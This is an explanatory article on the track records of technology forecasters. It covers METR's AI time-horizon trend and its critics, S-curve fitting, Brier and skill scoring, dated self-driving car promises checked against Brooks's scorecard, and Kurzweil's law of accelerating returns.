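# The track records of technology trend forecasters and their skeptics

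## Trend extrapolators, skeptics and what would count as skill

Technology forecasters predict when a technical capability will arrive, how well it will work or how widely people will use it. One common method is to extend a trend. The forecaster takes a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, such as computing power per dollar, assumes the rate will hold, and calculates when the quantity will reach some level that matters. An extrapolator is a forecaster who extends a growth trend, whether measured or merely asserted, and dates its consequences. A skeptic is a forecaster who publicly predicts that the trend or its promised consequences will come later than claimed, be smaller or not come at all. Some people are known for one stance, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an extrapolator, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a skeptic. Their predictions carry dates, so anyone can check them, but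 a fair check requires some arithmetic about growth and scoring.

### One trend, two readings

A much-discussed recent extrapolation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around 50 minutes, and this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By extending the trend, they projected that AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

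Eleven months later, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, interpreted the same data differently. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a curve that rises and then levels off, and found that growth had already passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. They are mild skeptics who said they were not making a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth plausible, and acknowledged that data alone cannot rule out either interpretation.

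Extrapolators and skeptics disagree about how much will happen and when, which is a separate question from whether it will be good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is an extrapolator and a deep pessimist. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI systems less than a year away, and that if they arrived that soon, they would probably kill everyone. Kurzweil extends similar curves but welcomes the future he expects. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a skeptic, expects the effects of advanced AI to unfold slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard, contrasts his view with both utopian and dystopian visions.

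### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it has become. If that doubling time is *T* years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every three years grows about 10-fold. A forecaster who mistakes one rate for the other is wrong by a factor of about three after ten years and about ten after twenty.

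Forecast dates are also more sensitive to errors in the rate than to errors in the starting level. The wait for a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, so an error in the rate affects every doubling, while an error in the starting level only adds or removes a doubling or so. Kwa and colleagues calculated both effects for their own forecast. OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month, which put the target 4.8 years away at 218 days per doubling. The date would slip by another 4.8 years if the true doubling time were twice as long, but by only 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long.

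The doubling time is a more robust measurement than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

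Even a well-measured rate can change. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at about 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A horizon of one working month is between two and three doublings beyond that, or nine to ten months away at the new pace and about eighteen at the old one. Either date falls before the window that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. They had noticed a faster trend in the 2024–2025 models, which would have moved the forecast up to around 2027, but they had only six models to support it and put less confidence in it.

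The usual objection to all this is that nothing doubles forever. Many growing quantities follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The standard version, the logistic curve, obeys a short equation:

growth per year = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *y* is the quantity, *k* its early growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to plain exponential growth. As *y* nears the ceiling the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year show how late the difference appears:

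| Year | Pure exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

At year three the outer columns differ by about 6%, well within the noise of most technology data, but by year ten they differ elevenfold. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) described a family of S-curves that grow as pure exponentials until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate early data contain no information about where the ceiling lies.

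People who fit S-curves tend to predict that growth will level off too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fits usually place the turning point close to the present. Their examples include decades of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 forecast of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total, less than a tenth of the cases recorded by September 2021. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy.

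The turning point that Ge and colleagues found, eight months before they published, fits that pattern. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed turn, so the fitted curve's ceiling must be below five hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR posted an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, on a somewhat larger set of tasks. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the ceiling.

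The more interesting part of their argument still holds. Ge and colleagues proved that multiplying several S-curves, each turning later than the one before, can keep overall growth going until the last one turns. They attribute one such curve to scaling up basic language models and the next to training models to reason step by step. An unbroken trend would then depend on a supply of new breakthroughs, and we can't tell from the past trend whether that supply will last. They put the turning point for reasoning at June 2026, and the November figures show no slowdown so far.

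### Three claims inside one forecast

A prediction that AI will replace some profession by 2030 assumes that the measured trend will continue, that a useful product will follow from it, and that society will adopt the product by the stated date. Any of these can fail even if the others hold, and their probabilities multiply. A forecaster who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps succeed, should give the whole prediction only a 51% chance.

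Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor similarly divide the spread of technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

Extrapolators and skeptics of AI now argue most about the step from trend to product. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human timings come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who know it. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),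 summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's employees, who judged none of them useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact multiples deserve caution because his projections rely on a conversion from a different benchmark index and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, the conversion alone would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

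How much the gap matters depends on whether it stays constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays the forecast by three years at the old pace and about eighteen months at the new one. Kwa and colleagues saw something like a constant gap in 2025, when models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If he is right, the delay will be longer than five doublings, and the benchmark trend cannot be used to predict when the product will arrive. However, his evidence covers only four months at one company, which is not much data to decide the question.

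Adoption is even harder to predict from a trend curve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a technology's social effects arise from how people and machines interact, and that they cannot be predicted from the logic of the technology alone. They note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the wave of election manipulation that many people predicted has not come.

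### Scoring a forecaster

Whether a forecaster deserves credit for a correct prediction depends on how well a baseline would have done. A baseline is a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Skill is accuracy beyond the baseline, shown over a full set of forecasts rather than a chosen few. By construction, forecasters who only repeat a baseline have no skill against it. This applies to extrapolators who only extend the trend line and to skeptics who always answer "not yet", which amounts to forecasting "no change".

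A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who has since joined METR, illustrates the comparison. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January she had to guess the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected that progress had sped up and chose 24. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided that she had been much too cautious and raised her guess to over 100. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which was closer to her January guess than to either the trend or her revised guess. However, the tasks had changed, the year still had weeks left, and one good guess is little evidence of skill.

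The Brier score, the usual measure for forecasts of whether an event will happen, comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on how to score them. For a set of forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

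Suppose companies have promised five products by the end of a year, and they kept 40% of such promises in the past. The baseline then gives each product a 40% chance. A bold forecaster and a cautious one each state their own probabilities, and two of the five products arrive on time.

| Product | Arrived? | Bold | Squared gap | Cautious | Squared gap | Baseline | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
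| A | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| B | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| C | no | 90% | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.16 |
| D | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| E | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.17** | | **0.15** | | **0.24** |

The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline and negative for one who does worse. The bold forecaster scores 1 − 0.17/0.24 = 0.29 and the cautious one 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.38, so both show some skill. The bold forecaster called four of the five products correctly but still came second, because the squared error on product C was 0.81, more than all the cautious forecaster's squared errors combined.

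Under this rule, forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state the chance one believes.

Calibration is separate from skill. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The baseline in the table is perfectly calibrated, since it gave all five products a 40% probability and two of them arrived. But its skill is zero by definition, because it doesn't distinguish likely products from unlikely ones. A skilled forecaster has to do that as well as give accurate probabilities. Five events are far too few to judge anybody's calibration. The bold forecaster's 90%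 forecasts came true two times out of three, which could easily be bad luck.

All these measures assume that someone has kept the full list of forecasts. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by the members still visible after the failures have disappeared. It distorts a single forecaster's record when people forget the misses, and a whole field's record when people stop quoting the unsuccessful forecasters. Deleting product C from the table raises the bold forecaster's skill score from 0.29 to 0.96, but the cautious one's only to 0.52.

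The same error can affect the data that forecasters extrapolate. METR takes the human time for most tasks from successful attempts alone. When ErnestScribbler also counted the failed attempts, the tasks looked harder, and the models' time horizons came out 28% to 47% longer.

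## Turning a promise into a claim that can be marked: self-driving cars

Brier scores and skill scores need outcomes that are clearly yes or no, and technology announcements rarely provide them. To mark an announcement, someone has to write down who made it, when, what date they gave and what would count as success. The written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true are called resolution criteria. Organizers of forecasting tournaments write them in advance, but company executives almost never do, so whoever marks their promises has to add the criteria afterwards, and two honest markers can reach opposite verdicts.

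Self-driving cars are a good case to practise on because executives gave dozens of dates for them in the 2010s, and nearly all of those dates have passed. Cars that partly match the promises now carry paying passengers.

### The dated promises

The industry's promises are much older than the current technology. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised autonomous cars by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair, according to Brooks (2022), *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, which draws on Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*.

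The recent run of forecast dates began around 2012. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that stopped updating in 2018, collects 26 of these forecasts, with the speaker, the date and a press report for each. The table takes its entries up to August 2016 from that page, and its later ones from Lyft, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, Tesla, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

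| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Driverless cars on the market | 2018 | Driverless rides for the public since 2020; no car on sale |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan, 2013 | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, able to handle city traffic | 2020 | Not delivered |
| Stefan Moser, Audi, 2014 | The next A8 drives itself with full autonomy | 2017 | Not delivered |
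| Elon Musk, Tesla, September 2015 | Fully autonomous Tesla ready, with approval one to three years later | 2018 | Owners must still supervise |
| Richard Holman, GM, May 2016 | Self-driving cars on the road, as most of the industry expected | 2020 | Depends on the reading |
| Harald Krueger, BMW, May 2016 | A self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | Not delivered |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Fully self-driving cars without steering wheel or pedals, for ride services | 2021 | Not delivered |
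| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Not delivered |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | 2017 | Not delivered |
| Cruise, before mid-2019 | Driverless taxi service in San Francisco | 2019 | Postponed; GM closed Cruise in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020; about 2,000 registered in Texas now |
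| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | 2025 | Two areas at the deadline, with staff in customers' cars |
| Musk, January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US, and in dozens of cities | 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas |
| Tesla, October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars | 2027 | Not yet due |

Companies sometimes withdrew a date openly. Emerj, a market research firm, quotes Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, as saying that the San Francisco launch would move past the end of 2019 because the cars needed many more test miles. A 2015 University of Maryland page gives 2020 as the year Google's car would reach the public, two years later than Brin's date.

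Musk's forecasts follow a different pattern, which is visible only when they are compared. In October 2014 he said true autonomy, which would let an owner sleep during the trip, was five or six years away, with approval taking another two or three. In December 2015 he said it was about two years away, and in November 2018 he expected it the following year. From then on he nearly always named the current year or the next. A forecast that is always a year away gives no information about the date. If owners do get unsupervised driving in 2027, that will be one correct forecast after at least six wrong ones.

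Musk's wording matters as much as his dates. He called the coast-to-coast drive a goal, which is a statement about effort. In 2019 he said there would be a million robotaxis "next year for sure", which is a forecast with a probability near 100%. When such a forecast is wrong, its Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, and there were none.

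### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, leads in the United States. It started charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018 with employees at the wheel, removed the driver for a restricted group of customers in 2019, and opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020. Brooks reported at the time that Waymo was aiming for 100 rides a week by the end of that year. In October 2026 the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week. If it met its 2020 target, weekly rides have doubled about every six months since.

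The number of cities Waymo served in September depends on how they are counted. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gives 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives 13 metropolitan areas for the same launch. Herger also reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, which total more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

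Growth has slowed in Waymo's largest state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses filings with the California regulator to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8% above the April peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways from May to late July after safety incidents, which partly explains the weak summer. Its cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

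Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began running a few cars without one. By August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, thought the whole Austin fleet was running without an employee aboard. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, lists the service in eight cities in Texas and Florida in November, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still have supervising drivers. Tesla has many registered cars, but they had driven only close to two million miles without staff aboard by the end of September, according to Su Yang's (2026) summary of the quarterly results for Tencent News. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the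 roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo's lead at 200 million miles.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Cruise was the first company with a regular service in a big city's downtown. GM, its owner, suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and disbanded the company in December 2024. In China, Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan and several other cities by 2025. Andrew Ng, its former chief scientist, had expected large numbers of self-driving cars on the road by 2019.

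### What counts as driverless

Much of the disagreement about these promises comes from different meanings of "autonomous". Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* reported, while the promises were still recent, that forecasts ranged from a few years to a few decades, partly because some people meant cars that drive themselves in certain conditions and others meant cars with no steering wheel.

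Engineers use a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no human driver, but only in a set area or suitable weather. Level 5 removes those limits, and Brooks noted in January 2026 that no company claimed to have reached it. The software that Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2 and had 1.74 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026.

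Even cautious analysts overestimated levels 4 and 5. ABI Research's *Car OEMs Target 2021 for Rollout of SAE Levels 4 and 5* forecast that levels 2 and 3 would make up 86% of the autonomous vehicles shipped in 2026, leaving 14% for levels 4 and 5. Their actual share must be far below 1%, since Waymo's and Tesla's driverless fleets number in the thousands and sales of level 2 cars in the millions.

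A company can truthfully call a Level 4 taxi driverless even if it works only on certain streets and chooses its own pick-up points. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, Brooks complained that the car rarely stopped right at his house. He had earlier published nine questions for reporters to ask any company that announces a driverless car. They include whether an employee is in the car, whether a remote person can intervene, how many cars that person watches, whether another vehicle follows behind, and whether a passenger can change the destination. The answers would make decent criteria for resolving a forecast.

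The hardest question to settle is whether a car that relies on remote helpers counts as driverless. Waymo's cars drive themselves but sometimes request guidance from a person in an operations centre. Brooks refused to count the October 2020 service as driverless because of this, and because Waymo would not say that each overseer handled more than one car. His objection had some force in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. The cars requested human confirmation at some of the dark signals, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

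Hubbard's figures give a rough measure of how much help the cars need. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles. In January, Brooks had said the usual belief was that cars needed help every few miles. The two rates may not measure the same thing, since a car can ask a question without stopping. But a person who steps in every 200 miles is not driving the car, and Brooks has moved toward this view. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agreed to count services with remote operators when he marks his prediction about driverless taxis, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat.

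Another dispute is over who owns the car. In the 2010s most people imagined a family car that drove its owner to work, but today's services are taxis. Tesla is now moving back towards the original idea. Private buyers could order a Cybercab from November, with a compulsory subscription of $299 a month (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Before the sale opened, Dow (2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*) argued that buyers would not be able to use it at all. Musk said at the company's October earnings call that Tesla would own most Cybercabs itself (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). Lambert (2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*) gives 2027 as the new date for the cars that people already own.

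Regulation adds one more ambiguity. The Drive's *How Long, Really, Until Self-Driving Cars Hit the Streets?* observed that carmakers' dates never made clear whether they allowed for the law and liability. Musk usually separated technical readiness from regulatory approval, which is to his credit as a forecaster. But this also made his forecasts hard to prove wrong, because nobody outside Tesla can check when a car is "ready" if regulators have not yet allowed it.

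### Three promises under two rules

Comparing promises fairly requires applying the same rule to each. Under the lenient rule here, a promise counts as kept once passengers from outside the company ride with nobody in the driver's seat, even if the service is small and staff sit elsewhere in the car or help remotely. The strict rule requires everything the speaker described, including the kind of car and who can have it, with no staff aboard.

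| Promise | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: driverless cars on the market by 2018 | Late: 2019 for a restricted group, October 2020 for the public | Not kept: Waymo sells rides, not cars |
| Ford, 2016: cars without wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021 | Not kept | Not kept |
| Tesla, January 2025: unsupervised paid service in Austin in June 2025 | Kept, on 22 June 2025 | Late: a few cars in January 2026, apparently the whole Austin fleet by August |

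The Tesla promise is the easiest of these to mark, because Musk named a city, a month and a type of service only five months in advance. Whether he kept it depends on how strictly we read the word "unsupervised". Musk chose that word himself, and an employee with a stop button sat in every car, so it seems fairer to read it strictly and count the promise as missed.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how late a promise was. Brin gave Google about six years and the public got driverless rides after eight, so he underestimated the wait by about a quarter. In 2015 Musk gave Tesla three years, and eleven years later its owners are still waiting. Both missed their deadlines, but Brin's date would have been far more useful to anyone planning around it.

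### Testing Brooks's count

Brooks keeps the best-known tally of these promises. He took a snapshot of Driverless Future's page on 27 March 2017, put the predictions on a slide and has updated it in his yearly reviews. The version in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, has 20 predictions by major executives, 18 of which had come due by the end of 2025. He counts none of those 18 as fulfilled, either on time or since.

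His totals have changed. In January 2021 he counted 21 predictions, 12 of which had come due, and a year later he counted 23, of which 17 had. The web page has 26 entries, including one from after his snapshot, and 23 of the 26 had dates no later than 2025.

The larger problem is that the entries contain different kinds of claim. About 14 of the 23 concern the speaker's own product, such as Audi's A8 or BMW's iNext. The other nine are about the industry or the world, so a rival's car can fulfil them. Holman of GM reported that most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said in 2012 that driverless cars would be available within ten years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2017 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Waymo's public service of October 2020 fulfils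 all three if one accepts remote helpers and counts a taxi ride as availability.

Brooks's score of zero is mostly right for the companies' predictions about their own products. Audi's case is typical. Moser promised full autonomy, but *Does your self-driving chariot await?* in Wallpaper* described a system for the new A8 that would take over when parking and in stop-and-go freeway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and would take over completely only on certain predefined routes. Google's and Toyota's dates are arguable. Toyota promised only autonomous highway driving by 2020, and it is unclear whether a supervised system would satisfy that. A lenient marker would therefore credit at least three of the 23, all of them general forecasts, which is still a very poor record.

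### What the executives were extrapolating

As Driverless Future summarizes them, none of the 26 forecasts includes a growth rate or any measured quantity. A usable measurement did exist, because California requires companies that test automated cars to report how often a human had to take over from automated driving. Google reported 0.8 takeovers per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 0.2 in 2016, a fourfold improvement in a year.

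American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. For take-overs to become that rare, the 2016 rate had to fall another hundredfold. This is a crude yardstick, because most take-overs would not have ended in a crash. If the rate had kept improving fourfold each year, the fall would have taken 3.3 years, ending in early 2020, the date the executives favoured. But Google's rate for 2017 was 0.18, and at that year's pace of improvement the same fall would take more than forty years. The rate then halved in 2018. A forecaster who had used the data honestly in 2017 would have had to give a range of several decades.

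The dates look more like convention than calculation. Eight of the 26 entries name 2020, in statements made between January 2013 and January 2017. Executives projecting from the state of the technology should have shifted their dates as four more years of testing came in. The clustering could equally reflect the appeal of a round number that sounds near but not too near.

Investment, another trend people might have extrapolated, measures confidence more than progress. Brooks cites Bloomberg's estimate that companies had spent $100 billion on self-driving cars, and notes that Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint effort after spending $3.6 billion. Uber paid $400 million to give away its self-driving division in December 2020.

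The engineering explanation for the misses is that early progress is a poor guide to later progress. Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Autocar in *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* that 80% of the way would come very quickly, but that a car that drives itself must have zero accidents. The remaining 20% consists of rare situations, which a company encounters only by driving a great many miles.

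Tesla now has a trend worth extrapolating, with the same caution. Its miles without staff aboard rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and to nearly two million by the end of that month, doubling about every month. Tesla would need nearly seven more doublings to reach 200 million miles, so a naive extrapolation puts it where Waymo is now by the spring of 2027. This assumes that Tesla's growth won't slow, but growth in Waymo's California rides already has. The miles also measure how many cars Tesla has sent out, and are weak evidence of how safely they drive.

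### Why companies announce dates

A company can profit from a confident prediction long before the predicted date. Brooks argues that Musk's predictions pushed up Tesla's share price, but he doesn't measure the effect. Investors did take the dates seriously. The fund manager ARK Invest, for example, included robotaxi income in its forecasts for Tesla's shares. Brooks also says that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for the self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

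Rivalry has the same effect. When Ford announced its date, BMW had already promised a fully autonomous car for the same year, according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*. Fields remarked that a few years earlier, people would have called it crazy for a carmaker's chief executive to make such an announcement. By 2016, a carmaker that offered no date risked looking as if it had fallen behind.

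Missing a date has few consequences. Investors sued Tesla in 2023 over Musk's statements about autonomous driving, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, accepting that the statements were corporate puffery, meaning optimism too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Vagueness thus makes a promise hard to mark and also protects the person who made it from liability.

The usual defence of ambitious dates is that they attract engineers and money, and that a company gets further by missing a hard deadline than by meeting an easy one. The record of Musk's company SpaceX supports this. It put astronauts into orbit in 2020, later than it had predicted, and Brooks admits that he did not foresee how often its Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It had flown 582 times by January 2026. Attracting money matters for self-driving cars too. By January 2026 three companies had deployed taxis with no driver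 on board in the United States. GM, Google or Amazon owned all or part of each, and Brooks thinks any new rival would need a lot of capital.

Waymo doesn't fit this defence well. Its promises in recent years have been modest, and Brooks credits it with keeping its word. For 2026 it announced five new cities, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and by September it was operating in all five and several more. Setting dates it could keep did not stop it from raising $5.6 billion to expand, though few companies have Google's backing.

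Overpromising may have harmed the technology too. Brooks thinks the prospect of full autonomy drew effort away from simpler projects, such as garages where cars park themselves and freeway lanes with built-in guidance for automated cars, which a consortium was developing in 1997. He believes companies could have had both working within a few years, but nobody can check this because neither was built. He concedes that he had a stake in the idea, because he had wrongly expected others to take up these projects.

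## Marking a whole list with independent judges: Ray Kurzweil and other futurists

Brooks's tally took one or two promises from each of about twenty executives, so it measures an industry better than any one person. Judging a single forecaster requires a full list of their predictions, and few forecasters have left one. Kurzweil, who made his name by inventing an optical scanner that could read any typeface, left such a list in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The passages on 2009 and 2019 each contain more than a hundred statements that we can now mark.

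The list has to be complete because anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right. A forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can point to 20 successes. Critics can likewise pick out the failures. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019*, a 2019 blog post, goes through eleven failures and concludes that he was very wrong, but his list for 2019 has 105 statements, and eleven misses are weak evidence about the other 94. Kurzweil has reasonably complained about this kind of selection.

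The marker should also be someone other than the forecaster. Forecasters will naturally read an ambiguous sentence the way they meant it, and their reputations depend on the result.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his forecasts from a single idea, set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that technological progress speeds itself up. People use existing technology to make better technology, as when engineers design new computers on today's machines, and success attracts money that speeds up progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and levels off, but by then researchers have developed a replacement, so the overall measure keeps growing. He counted five such methods in computing since the 1890 US census and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. Ge and colleagues' proof about S-curves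 allows for growth of this kind as long as new curves keep arriving. Kurzweil assumes that they will, at least for this century.

Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curve upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

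A short model explains the bend. Let *V* be computing speed per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do, which is *V* times their spending on it. With constant spending, *V* grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially at a rate *k*, the solution is

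*V*(*t*) = *V*(0) × exp[(*c*/*k*) × (e^(*kt*) − 1)]

where *c* is the growth rate of *V* at the start. This is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The final formula printed in the essay has a slip in it, and gives an exponent that grows only with the square of time.) The curve he actually fitted to the machines is a true double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

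The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The curve reaches that level around 2023, the year he gave for a $1,000 computer to match a brain.

That date depends heavily on the bend in the curve, which shortens the fitted doubling time from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. If it had stayed at 14 months, the date would be about 2028, and if it had gone back to two years, about 2046. Kurzweil was more worried about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power, and calculated that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the date by only about nine years. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, does give a figure a thousand times higher, for a simulation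 that reproduces each signal between neurons in more detail. But the nine-year delay also depends on doubling continuing to speed up, and at two years per doubling, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

Dan Luu, a programmer who marked Kurzweil's predictions in 2022, thinks much of the bend comes from very old machines that used a different technology. He recalls that when Kurzweil was writing, even undergraduates learned that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, which a curve fitted to past speeds does not take into account.

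Kurzweil has also changed the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology, but in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he restricted it to information technologies. There he dismissed a joke about razors with ever more blades by saying that shavers are not yet an information technology, and he declared that medicine had just become one. This lets anyone explain a lagging technology by saying that it is not yet an information technology.

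Most of the 1999 predictions are about products and habits, such as what people wear, how they learn and who drives the car, but the formula covers only the trend.

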